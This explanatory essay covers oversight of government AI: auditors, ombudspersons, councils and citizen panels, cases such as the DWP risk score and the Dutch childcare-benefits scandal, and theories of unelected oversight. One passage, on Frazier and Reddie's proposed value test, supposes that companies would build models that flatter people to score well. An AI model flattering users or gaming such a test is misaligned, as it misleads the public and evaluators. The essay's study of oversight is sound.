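# Independent oversight of government AI: auditors, ombudspersons, citizen panels and the values cities adopt

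## What does it mean to oversee a government's use of AI?

Governments use artificial intelligence to select benefit claims for checking, answer questions from the public, draft letters and find overgrown gardens. Overseeing that use means finding out what the systems do, judging whether it is acceptable, and getting it changed if it is not. Parliaments, courts, auditors and ombudspersons did this for the ordinary work of government long before governments used software. The main difference with AI is that decisions about things like a person's rent or garden take shape further from the politicians who answer to voters.

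Public-sector AI means any AI or automated scoring system that a government body uses in its work. The term covers simple statistical scores as well as chatbots, because a person whose payment stops has the same interest in knowing why, whatever kind of software was involved.

### Three systems at work

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of Britain's benefits, has used a risk score since 2021-22. A risk score is a number that a system gives a person or case so that staff know whom to check first. The department trained its algorithm on records of past claimants and fraud referrals, and the algorithm now flags possible fraud or error in new requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported from a National Audit Office (NAO) review that a caseworker examines each flagged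 claim by hand and the software makes no decisions. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says that the model profiled around one million people in a single year.

In Dallas, cameras on garbage trucks photograph homes, and software gives the homes a "blight score" for things like tall grass and debris. The score ranks a place against other areas, according to Smart Cities Dive, and inspectors use it to decide where to go first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry on the system, *Dallas Deploys AI Cameras on Garbage Trucks for Property Surveillance* (2026), lists over 21,000 flagged properties, which led to enforcement notices and possible fines. Software wrote that entry from news reports, so the number deserves some caution.

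Governments also use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for office work. The United States International Trade Commission (USITC), a small federal agency, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) as a tool for sorting incoming email and writing first drafts of documents and communication materials. These tasks don't involve scoring people, but a letter that explains a refusal badly or leaves out the right to appeal can harm its reader as much as being wrongly flagged.

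The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries in its 2025 survey used AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part. Each country counts once however many systems it runs, so the figure doesn't measure how extensively each government uses AI. Thirty-one countries used AI for internal processes, 27 for public services and only 13 for policymaking. The US federal government keeps its own tally, which Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives as 3,611 use cases in 2025. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

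### Public values

Public values are the rights, duties and aims that a community expects its government to respect, such as equal treatment, privacy, careful spending and the chance to object. Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, asked more than 2,000 US citizens what counts as a public value and separated "consensus" values from "contested" ones. He found widespread agreement on a handful.

People can agree on a list of public values and still disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. KPU's *Public sector values*, a Canadian teaching text, puts majority rule and the protection of minorities under the same heading, and any government has to honour both. The DWP's score raises the same problem. Careful spending means sending caseworkers where reviews yield the most, but equal treatment may rule that out if it leads to reviewing one age group far more often than another. Someone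 has to choose a threshold, which determines how many honest people have to wait during checks for each fraud that staff catch. Choosing this technical setting also means judging how much inconvenience to innocent people a pound of savings justifies.

### The chain of delegation

In a democracy, that judgement is supposed to trace back to voters. They choose representatives, meaning the elected members of parliaments and councils and the elected executives who answer to them or to voters. Representatives pass laws and budgets, an executive carries them out through agencies, and agencies buy much of their software from the suppliers who build it. Huntsville, Alabama, was an example of this chain in July 2025, when its council was due to decide on truck cameras like those in Dallas. According to Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025), city administrator John Hamilton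 argued for the system, and a firm called City Detect offered the software, which would tag weeds. Hamilton promised that the system would issue no automatic fines.

Something can go missing at each handover.

A vote gives representatives very little information, because it covers taxes, schools and a candidate's character all at once, and because voters who have never heard of risk scores cannot express a view on them.

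*From representatives to the executive.* A law can require a ministry to prevent fraud and to treat claimants alike without specifying how to trade one off against the other. Officials then know more than the legislators who instructed them. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a long dispute over the consequences. One camp assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation is in effect abdication. The other points to the large amount of oversight that legislators do and assumes that it is enough. Both camps assume an answer to the question that matters, which is whether legislators can learn what officials are doing.

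When the executive passes broad aims to an agency, they become targets, and the aims with a number attached are preserved best. The DWP set out to spend around £70 million over three years on advanced analytics and to save around £6.1 billion by 2030-31. A savings target is easy to pass on, but a limit on how many honest claimants may face a review is harder to write, and an agency can meet its savings target without having such a limit.

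An agency that buys an AI system may know only as much about it as the contract requires the supplier to disclose. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that most entries in the 2025 US federal AI inventory give no details of how the agency obtained the system. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, contractors were involved in about 63%, and in 72% of those fully deployed.

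A risk score can single out a group without anyone programming it to do so. If caseworkers in earlier years referred some groups more readily, an algorithm trained on their records can repeat that pattern. The NAO called this kind of bias an inherent risk of machine learning, and the DWP now runs a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias involving older claimants. According to Brookings, an administrator can trace an ordinary database query step by step, but the reasons for an AI system's suggestion may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

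Some government use of AI bypasses most of the chain of delegation. The OECD describes "shadow AI", where public servants use personal accounts on commercial chatbots for work without approval. No representative, minister or procurement officer delegated anything in these cases, and overseers may have no record to inspect.

### Before, during and after use

Oversight is an attempt to restore lost accountability. The OECD's *Oversight*, a chapter of its handbook on public integrity, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability therefore has two parts, answerability and enforcement, and a body may have plenty of one and hardly any of the other. The chapter also separates internal control, which sits inside the bureaucratic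 chain of command, from external oversight. Internal controllers catch most irregularities, but they may lack the independence to investigate their own superiors.

What a forum can learn about an AI system depends on when it reviews it. Before the system is used, the forum can still reject it, but the evidence is thin because nobody yet knows how the system behaves on the real population. Axios' *Huntsville council postpones vote on garbage truck AI cameras* (2025) reported that the council put off its vote after around a dozen residents spoke against putting the cameras on garbage trucks. Some objected to weekly photographs of their homes, and others said the system might bear hardest on people unable to maintain their yards. Canada requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. The assessment is a written examination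 of whom the system affects and how to limit harm.

Oversight also depends on which systems count as risky enough to check. In 2024, American agencies had to give extra information on systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. In 2025, the requirement changed to cover systems that were "the principal basis" for those outcomes. Brookings matched over 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 85% of those labeled under the 2024 test kept an equivalent label. The other 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies attributed more than half of these 32 changes to the new wording.

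**During use**, overseers can watch for drift, the gradual change in a system's behaviour as data and circumstances shift. The DWP's weekly fairness analysis is an internal check of this kind. A public algorithm register, which lists the systems a government uses, lets outsiders watch as well. **After use**, once decisions have reached people, auditors can examine outcomes and individuals can complain. The evidence is good by then, but some of the harm has already happened.

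Governments promise these checks more often than they carry them out. Of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey, 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 12 had internal review committees, 11 audited systems after deployment, 8 had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain, and 6 kept an open register. Even a binding rule may not be enough. In the United States, Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact systems in deployment in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires.

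### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known account of how politicians oversee government agencies comes from the study of the US Congress. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the overseer examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a fire alarm, the overseer sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report problems, and acts when they do.

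Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarises a reply to the charge that Congress neglected its duty because it did so little direct monitoring. Congress may still have control, because it can rely on constituents and interest groups to raise the alarm, and the prospect of an alarm deters some misconduct. It can also influence who raises the alarm by making it easier for particular groups to reach an agency. Bawn objects that the people who raise the alarm are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible. She expects their views to be more extreme than those of either the legislature or the agency. She also notes that an unorganised group has to work just to learn how a decision will affect it.

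This last point matters a great deal with AI because a risk score, unlike smoke, is usually invisible. A claimant whom the DWP's model has wrongly flagged for investigation sees a review and perhaps a delay. Unless somebody tells her, she cannot know that a score lay behind it, let alone whether the model flags people of her age or nationality more often than others. Someone would need the figures for all claimants to see that.

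The same model has set off an alarm. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination against certain nationalities in claims for advances. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) traces the concern to stakeholder reports and independent research, and records the outcome as no further action. So the alarm came largely from organisations with the time to investigate, as Bawn would have predicted. The NAO's findings on the model came from a patrol, because an auditor examines a department's spending without waiting for a claimant to complain. Elected politicians also got involved, but slowly. Five years after the launch, Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) quoted the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts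 Committee on the need for departments to be open about machine learning.

### Independent bodies, in law and in practice

An overseer is independent if elected politicians cannot tell it how to decide individual cases, dismiss it at will or deprive it of funding without a public act. Four kinds of independent overseer matter most for public-sector AI.

- An **audit institution** examines the spending, legality and performance of government and reports in public. National ones, such as the NAO, go by the name of supreme audit institutions.
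- An **ombudsperson** investigates complaints about public bodies and usually recommends a remedy, without the power to order one. Many can also open an own-initiative inquiry, which needs no complaint.
- A **citizen panel** is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgement. A standing advisory board is a different thing, a permanent group of residents or experts whom a government appoints.
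- A **specialised office** supervises a particular subject, such as data protection or AI. Spain's Agency for the Supervision of AI is one.

Courts can strike down unlawful government decisions, but only after somebody sues. Ombudspersons also act mostly on complaints. The Danish ombudsperson handled 5,272 cases in 2021 and opened 148 of them, under 3%, on its own initiative, according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), a set of country assessments from the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany.

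These bodies differ in legal status. Ombudspersons and audit institutions often have a place in the constitution. The OECD's handbook classes enforcement agencies as part of the executive, with special guarantees for how they work. A citizen panel often has no legal status, and the government that convenes it may also write the question it considers.

Strong legal protection does not determine how much an overseer can do. Austria's parliament elects the head of the Court of Audit for a single twelve-year term, so the head has no reason to seek favor in hope of reappointment. But the parliamentary majority decides what happens to the Court's reports and, according to SGI, sides with the cabinet in cases of doubt. The Court's influence comes mainly through public opinion. In Germany, members of the Federal Court of Audit are as independent as judges, and only a court can remove them. Their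 budget of about €187 million is still negotiated politically, however, and ministries that reject the Court's advice need only explain why.

Finland is a difficult case. In 2021 its parliament dismissed the head of the National Audit Office during a scandal, without consulting the judiciary. The dismissal resembles what legal independence exists to prevent, but parliament acted in public and appointed a new, independent head, and a court later convicted the former one. Under the German rule, the decision would have had to wait for a judge.

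## How far can elected representatives keep government AI in line with public values?

Voters can remove representatives whose choices about government AI they dislike. Unlike auditors and ombudspersons, councils and parliaments don't face the objection that nobody elected them.

Representatives also have more tools than any other overseer. They make the law under which an agency works and approve its budget, so they can forbid a system or refuse to pay for it. Ministers have to answer their questions. Many parliaments can open an inquiry, as the Dutch one did in 2020 into how the state had ruined thousands of parents, with ministers giving evidence under oath. City politicians can also change the rules, and in April 2021 a group of green, left and social liberal parties in Amsterdam proposed a wider role for the city's personal data commission. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller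 and colleagues, 2023) reports that the city extended the commission's remit to algorithms and data ethics that December.

### Approval before use

Elected representatives' questions and inquiries usually come after the harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes that agencies should need approval before they use an algorithm for any high-stakes purpose.

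Green criticizes governments' usual safeguard, a person who checks what the algorithm produces. He collected 41 documents on human oversight, including laws, bills and official guidance, and compared their assumptions with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to automated advice even after training, explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and when they override an algorithm they tend to make the decision worse. Green argues that requiring human oversight can even do harm, because it lets managers and suppliers shift blame to the people who use the algorithm. After facial recognition led the Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it.

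Green would require an agency to first write a report justifying the algorithm's use in the decision. He would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how reliable the algorithm proves in tests for that task. A reliable algorithm could largely make decisions that follow fixed rules, but an unreliable one should not be used for decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would use the system, showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. By this standard, the DWP would have to show that caseworkers catch the model's mistakes, not just that they examine every flagged claim.

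The agency then publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's permission before they use surveillance technology. Councillors discuss a public report on the technology at an open meeting and then vote. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

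Notice and comment is a much weaker check because the agency makes the final decision itself, subject to court review, whereas councillors in Cambridge can say no. Unless a legislature reserves the vote for itself, Green's proposal gives representatives a veto only in cities. The full proposal also has no track record, since none of the policies he surveyed required public approval or advance testing of how staff and algorithms work together.

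### What a council's promise leaves open

A veto is useful only if the council knows what to look at. Suppose a city receives 1,000 benefit applications, of which 50 contain serious errors. The city's model scores each application, and staff check every one above some threshold. One threshold flags 100 applicants and finds 35 of the errors, while a lower one flags 300 and finds 45.

| | Narrow threshold | Wide threshold |
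|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Errors found, out of 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 5 |
| People wrongly flagged | 65 | 255 |
| Share of the 950 sound applications flagged | 6.8% | 26.8% |

The council's promise of "fair and careful use of public money" is consistent with either threshold. Supporters of the narrow one can argue that it is fair to leave people with sound applications alone and that public money also pays for staff time, while supporters of the wide one can argue that a careful government finds nine errors in ten.

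Moving from the narrow threshold to the wide one adds 200 checks, which find ten more errors and delay 190 more people who have done nothing wrong. If a check costs €100 in staff time, the extra checks cost €20,000, so they pay for themselves when the average error is worth more than €2,000. But that calculation leaves out the 190 people's wait. If the council doesn't decide how much that wait matters, an official or a supplier's engineer will do so by setting the threshold.

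The council could write a promise that excludes some thresholds. "Flag no more than one sound application in ten" rules out the wide threshold, and "find at least 80% of serious errors" rules out the narrow one, which finds 70%. If the council adopts both limits, neither threshold passes, and it must pay for a better model or relax a limit. The council would also want the same figures for separate groups of applicants, though definitions of fairness can conflict.

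Santoro (2026) writes in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that by the time residents see bad outcomes and complain to elected officials, designers have already fixed the priorities that produced them. He would have legislatures set basic limits in advance and require suppliers to show how their systems implement these limits before they win a contract. Rymon (2025) goes further in a literature review, *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, and expects representatives to become architects of automated decision systems, guiding the translation of contested ideas such as fairness into technical settings.

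Both authors argue about what should or may happen, and neither shows a council doing it. Councillors can't vote on every setting of every system, and the right threshold moves as the applicants change. But they could vote on the limits and require officials to return to the council when a system goes outside them.

### What Amsterdam's civil servants said

Alfrink and colleagues offer some evidence from Amsterdam. They showed 17 of the city's civil servants who work with AI a two-minute video they had made about an imaginary camera car that spots rubbish in the street. In the video, residents challenge the system and the city improves it. The researchers interviewed each civil servant by video call, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, between May and September 2022. They picked five participants themselves and found the others through those five. Ten of the 17 worked in urban innovation and research,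 and only two in legal affairs. The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes, so the study shows what worried these officials but can't show how common the problems are.

Sixteen respondents touched on democratic control. Several pointed out that the city's executive has discretion to use AI, and respondents thought this decision should be political, with a debate in the council. But the alderpersons, who sit on the executive and commission the systems, often know too little about them to debate them properly with councillors. The developers have that knowledge but are not accountable to voters.

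One respondent described a model that finds objects in images and scored 0.8 on "intersection over union", which measures how far the area the model marks overlaps with the true area. People inside the city organisation called this 80% accuracy, which is a different measure. A councillor who gets the figure second-hand has little chance of catching the mistake.

However, the researchers didn't interview any alderpersons or councillors, and people who build a system may be too quick to blame opposition on ignorance. One respondent had helped develop a proposal to use AI in assessing applications for social assistance. A consultative council advised against it, and the respondent felt that its members had not fully understood the design, though they may have understood it and disliked it.

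Suppliers make the gap in knowledge harder to close. When Amsterdam buys a service, it controls the technology mainly through the conditions of purchase, and some purchasing managers neglect these because they think they are buying a service, not an algorithm. Contracts typically run for three years, so if the city decides halfway through that it wants more transparency, it has to wait for the next tender. When a supplier withholds information from councillors, the city's own contract may therefore allow it. Green counts an algorithm as trustworthy only if outsiders can see its source code, its training data and how developers built it. His test would help here, because a council could demand all three before the contract starts.

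**Old rules** can also keep a previous council's priorities in force after an election. Developers turn a council's political preferences into business rules, which are instructions for handling particular kinds of case, and then into code. When a new administration changes the policy, nobody routinely updates the rules and the software. This problem looks easier to fix than the others, since a city could review its systems after each election. In one project, the city already chose what to outsource mainly by how often it expected changes in the law to require updates.

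### When politicians need the system to work

Even representatives who understand a system well may prefer not to find fault with it. In a parliamentary system, the governing parties keep the cabinet in office, so their members suffer politically if they expose the failure of a programme that their own ministers launched. Agencies have a similar reason to overlook problems. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* warns that the money already spent on a tool can distort an agency's judgement of whether it works, and that risk assessments can turn into box-ticking under pressure to cut budgets.

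The Dutch tax office had a written incentive of this kind. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks on benefits, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. Its benefits department worked on that basis until 2019, so finding more errors in parents' paperwork made its accounts look better.

### Who knew what in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

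Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid working parents a childcare allowance. The Ministry of Social Affairs makes the policy, and the tax office, under the Ministry of Finance, pays and reclaims the money. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by eight MPs, is the fullest account of what went wrong.

- 2004–05: The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, on the view that exceptions would jam a system built for mass payments. MPs tabled an amendment with such a clause and never voted on it.
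- 2009: The tax office asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, about parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare costs. He advised a reduced allowance and an individual assessment. The tax office chose a harsher reading, "all or nothing", and took it to the courts for confirmation without putting it to politicians. The courts accepted it. A missing signature could now cost a parent a whole year's allowance.
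- 2010–11: MPs knew by now that innocent parents were paying. The House passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies and not from parents who had acted in good faith. The minister replied that the law required repayment from the parents.
- 2013: After a Bulgarian gang claimed benefits with fake addresses, the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, promised tougher checks. He told the House that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. The tax office screened applications with a risk model and set up a team to pursue fraudulent agencies.
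- 2014: The tax office stopped the allowance of about 232 families who used the same agency. Late in the year officials told the next junior minister, Eric Wiebes, that "all or nothing" could cause parents serious financial problems. He favoured a milder rule, but he let the matter drop after officials at Social Affairs opposed a change.
- 2015: Senior tax officials noted that politicians ought to discuss the "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, meaning the assumption that a fifth of the parents in a suspect group were innocent. They had no data behind the ratio. The item sat on their action list for a long time and then disappeared.
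- March 2017: An internal adviser recommended compensating the families. Managers decided against it and nobody told Wiebes.
- August 2017: The National Ombudsman published a report on the 232 families, which had begun with a lawyer's complaint in February 2016. Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, found that the tax office had stopped the payments before asking parents for evidence. It had missed the legal deadline on 41% of the objections, by 18 months on average. The Ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation.
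- September 2017: MPs asked whether the parents had suffered unnecessarily. Wiebes answered that there was no evidence of it. He later told the inquiry that this answer was idiotic.
- 2019: Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, had treated the 232 families as an isolated case. He changed his mind in June, after journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws questioned the tax office. The Council of State abandoned its case law on "all or nothing" in October. In November Snel suspended forced collection, at the insistence of the House.
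- 2020: The data protection authority found that the risk model had discriminated by nationality. Its investigation began, according to DutchNews.nl (2020), when a daycare centre and a childminding agency reported their suspicions. Half the parents at the daycare centre had lost their allowance, almost all of them people with foreign backgrounds. The tax office denied choosing whom to investigate by nationality.
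- December 2020 to January 2021: The parliamentary committee published its report, and BBC News' *Netherlands* (2021) reported the resignation of the cabinet four weeks later.

MPs used nearly every tool they had, but most of their questions before 2019 failed because the answers were vague or false. The inquiry found that the House had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. The cabinet also withheld documents because, it said, they contained officials' personal views on policy. The Ombudsman and the journalists supplied much of the missing evidence. But in 2017 the government turned down the Ombudsman's call to compensate the families as a group, and most of them got their money only at the end of 2019, after months of pressure in the House. In this case the Ombudsman could uncover evidence, but it took the House to force the government to act.

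The House also bears some responsibility. Parliament could have added a hardship clause in any year from 2005, and its own motion shows that it knew about innocent parents in 2010. The committee also blamed political pressure on the tax office to be hard on fraud, so officials were partly doing what representatives had asked for. Weekers did lose his job over benefits in early 2014, but the issue was a new rule on bank accounts that had delayed payments to many people. A few hundred families with ruinous debts were easier to overlook. The House had also left its own role out of the committee's terms of reference, except where it had played a prominent part.

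### Which failures were the algorithm's?

The risk model decided which applications got an extra check. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship. The data protection authority found discrimination from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The algorithm and the people who chose its indicators are to blame for this discrimination.

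The model didn't select the 232 families, though. According to van den Berg and colleagues, an anti-fraud team had received tips about childminding and advised a closer look at this agency. Inspectors visited twenty childminders and examined the agency's books. Neither investigation reached a firm conclusion about any parent's entitlement, but officials stopped payments to all the families.

Human decisions also caused the crushing debts. Parliament left out the hardship clause, the tax office chose an "all or nothing" approach that the law didn't require, and the courts approved it. Between 2012 and 2019, the tax office accused some 25,000 to 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. The government later checked a sample of these cases and found that, by the standards of 2020, the accusation was unjustified in 94% of them.

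I think the law and its application caused most of the financial damage, and the model helped determine who suffered it. If the model had been unbiased but the law unchanged, the tax office would still have demanded a year's allowance back over a missing signature, but from a different mix of parents. If the law had been proportionate but the model still biased, parents of foreign nationality would have faced discrimination through more checks and longer waits, but a small mistake would have led to a small bill. The inquiry can't be used to quantify this, because the House excluded risk profiles that included nationality from the inquiry's remit.

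DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) covers a later parliamentary committee and notes that social workers removed over 1,600 children of parents affected by the childcare benefit scandal from their homes. In December 2024 Sandra Palmen, a former civil servant who had urged compensation in 2017, took over the scandal portfolio as a junior minister, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024).

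NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation, based on seven insiders and internal documents, which found that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more in compensation without really being victims. Officials had warned against the payments. If the insiders are right, the government again failed to look closely enough at individual cases, this time in parents' favour.

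### Models that come with values already in them

The Dutch House could at least have asked which indicators the tax office had put into its model, but a government that buys a general-purpose language model gets one that a company has already shaped. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, point out that a small number of engineers at a few companies determine how a model tends to respond, through training data, training methods and company rules on what the model must refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and these differ in approach. But no law requires companies to disclose how they arrive at a model's character.

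Government AI can influence representatives themselves. In October 2025 the North Dakota Legislative Council began using AI to help summarise bills. What a summary leaves out may affect how a lawmaker votes.

Executive Order 14319 tells US federal agencies to buy models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Frazier and Reddie cite tests by *The Washington Post* in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. The order doesn't make clear how agencies should weigh such results, or how much slant should rule a model out.

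Their alternative is to measure how closely a model's reasoning follows the public's. A citizen panel would work through hypothetical cases in one field, such as policing, and give a decision and reasons for each. The models would get the same material, and agencies would give a significant preference to the one whose decisions and reasons came closest. A new federal commission would run the process and keep the cases secret until the test, so companies couldn't train their models on them. Congress would protect the commissioners with staggered six-year terms.

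Frazier and Reddie acknowledge weaknesses in the score. It rewards agreement with the public even where the public is wrong, and companies would start to build models that flatter people. The public has no single view on abortion or guns, so on those subjects Frazier and Reddie would test whether a model presents the competing positions fairly. On technical subjects such as bank capital, the panel would depend heavily on the experts who briefed it. Companies also replace their models often, so each score would soon be out of date.

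The commission would only advise. Elected officials and agency heads could still pick a model that scored badly if they thought the law or technical facts justified the difference, but the score would be public.

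## By what right does an unelected body oversee an elected government?

Frazier and Reddie's commission would only advise, but its members would still publicly judge the choices of elected officials. An auditor who criticises a ministry does the same, as does an ombudsperson who tells a minister to apologise. Voters didn't choose these people and can't dismiss them, so their authority has to come from something other than an election.

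Political scientists call unelected bodies of this kind non-majoritarian institutions. Majone's *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* defines them as bodies that do important public work, such as regulating the economy, without being directly accountable to voters or their elected representatives. Most of the theory concerns central banks and regulators, which make their own decisions. An auditor mostly comments on other people's decisions, so it may need less justification than a central bank does.

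### Promises that outlast an election

One defence is that an unelected body can make a government's promises believable when the government will later want to break them. A government that promises low inflation can gain by cutting interest rates just before an election. People expect this, so they doubt the promise even when the government means it. If the government hands interest rates to a central bank that it can't instruct, it gives up the power to break its word, and people can believe the promise. Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, puts the conclusion in his subtitle, "Why Democracies Need Non-Majoritarian Institutions".

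The economist Dani Rodrik, writing for Social Europe, argues that it sometimes makes sense for an electorate to limit its own future choices, which he calls "democratic delegation". Italy did so by joining the euro, and it can no longer choose its own inflation target or devalue against foreign currencies.

A council that buys a risk model faces a similar temptation. It may promise to spare honest applicants needless checks, then run short of money in a year when a lower threshold for checks would catch more errors. An auditor makes it harder to drop the promise quietly. But the auditor doesn't set the threshold the way a central bank sets interest rates, so the council can still break its word if it accepts the embarrassment.

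In the 1990s Majone thought that unelected bodies raised fairly minor problems of legitimacy because their tasks were narrow and their independence limited, but that doubts would grow in proportion to their role. He later contrasted the European Central Bank, which has one overriding objective that anyone can check against published inflation figures, with the European Commission, which has so many tasks that its performance is hard to judge. By 2014 he was much gloomier. The central bank was by then one of three institutions reviewing the reforms that indebted countries had to make in return for rescue loans. Majone relates that in 2011 the German parliament's finance committee saw Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament did.

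An overseer of government AI has no single measure of success comparable to the inflation rate. It has to consider accuracy, discrimination, privacy and cost, which can conflict, so it resembles the Commission more than the central bank unless legislators narrow its task. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, would respond to such doubts by strengthening the accountability of independent bodies without reducing their independence.

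Independent institutions in Europe have also claimed to take a longer view than politicians who face re-election. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on the European Union, argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated when governments and institutions alike move from one emergency to the next. The claim is even weaker for AI, because a supplier may replace the model before an overseer has finished studying it.

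### Judges in their own cause

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) gives a different reason for taking some decisions out of politicians' hands. He begins with the principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Politicians who want to win the next election shouldn't draw the boundaries of their own constituencies, which is why many countries leave that to an electoral commission. Parliament keeps ultimate control over the commission but doesn't direct its decisions.

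Pettit thinks elections also distort decisions by rewarding politicians who inflame the public. His example is the 1988 US presidential campaign. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, ran a relatively lenient prison system, and the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. But a prisoner on temporary release committed a horrific crime, George Bush publicised it, and Dukakis arguably lost the initiative. Pettit would give sentencing guidelines to a commission of experts and members of the public, which would judge any change by its total costs and benefits.

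Benefit fraud is prone to the same politics. After the Bulgarian fraud of 2013, a Dutch minister promised tougher checks, while for years almost no one noticed the thousands of parents with ruinous debts.

For Pettit, whether an unelected commission is democratic depends on the purpose of democracy. If that purpose is to carry out the people's collective will, any transfer of power to unelected officials weakens democracy. Pettit prefers to see the purpose as making government answer to the considerations that people accept as relevant in public arguments about policy. Elections help because candidates compete to find policies that people have reason to support, but they are poor at blocking policies that serve only a majority, or only insiders who can hide what they are doing. So the people also need to act as editors of the policies their representatives write.

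An editor who never touches an article still shares responsibility for it, because he could have stepped in. Writers also censor themselves when they expect him to object. Courts and ombudspersons give citizens an editor's kind of power by hearing their challenges to government decisions. Pettit counts auditors among the officials who make such challenges less necessary, because they work at a distance from politicians and prevent abuses that people would otherwise have to contest one by one. Auditing suits risk scores because people can't contest a score they don't know exists. In a lecture twenty years later, Pettit (2024) still counted relatively independent bodies, such as a bureau of statistics, as part of a system of popular control.

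The weak point is that people can accept the same considerations and weigh them differently, which Pettit acknowledges is perhaps the usual case. He suggests that they may still agree on a procedure, such as a majority vote among representatives, referral to an impartial committee or even a lottery. For instance, everyone might accept that both public money and honest applicants' time matter when a city sets a threshold. Pettit's theory would then allow either the council or an independent committee to decide how to balance them, but it doesn't determine which. For issues that organised lobbies dominate, he favours polling a random sample of a few hundred people after they have studied the question, though whether people chosen by lot may speak for everyone else is disputed.

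Pierre Rosanvallon, a French historian of democracy, grounds the authority of independent bodies in impartiality. In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2011), he argues that the majority an election produces is not the whole people, and that citizens also expect the state to belong to no party. An independent authority can serve everyone by keeping its distance from every particular interest. A statute can't guarantee this, because the authority has to keep demonstrating its impartiality through its conduct. An auditor who examined only the opposition's favourite programmes would lose its claim to impartiality, even if the law still called the office independent.

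### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, doesn't think expertise alone gives anyone a right to public power. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he sets conditions for handing power to an independent agency. Legislators must give the agency a clear aim, so that outsiders can tell whether it is succeeding. The agency must not make large choices about values or who gains and who loses. It must also explain publicly how it uses its discretion and give reasons for its decisions.

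These conditions suit a central bank with an inflation target, but even there much depends on what counts as "large", because any interest rate moves money between savers and borrowers. The threshold for a benefits check raises the same doubt about what is "large".

### Good decisions that nobody voted for

In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) make a case against unelected power that applies even when its results are good. They imagine a company that supplies software for high-stakes decisions to a government that doesn't understand how the software works. The company's chief executive has sounder ethical and economic principles than anyone in the government, and she builds them into the software in place of the government's own. The community ends up better off, but Loi and Spielkamp argue that it no longer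 governs itself and lives under a "(benign)" technocracy.

Loi and Spielkamp's target is the supplier, but their argument applies equally to an auditor who quietly imposed wiser standards than the council's. It also defeats the most natural defence of experts, that they decide better, because if self-government has value in itself, better decisions can't make up for losing it. The argument won't persuade someone who cares only about results, and they accept that some people will find the principle unpersuasive if the public turns out to lack the interest or skill to take part.

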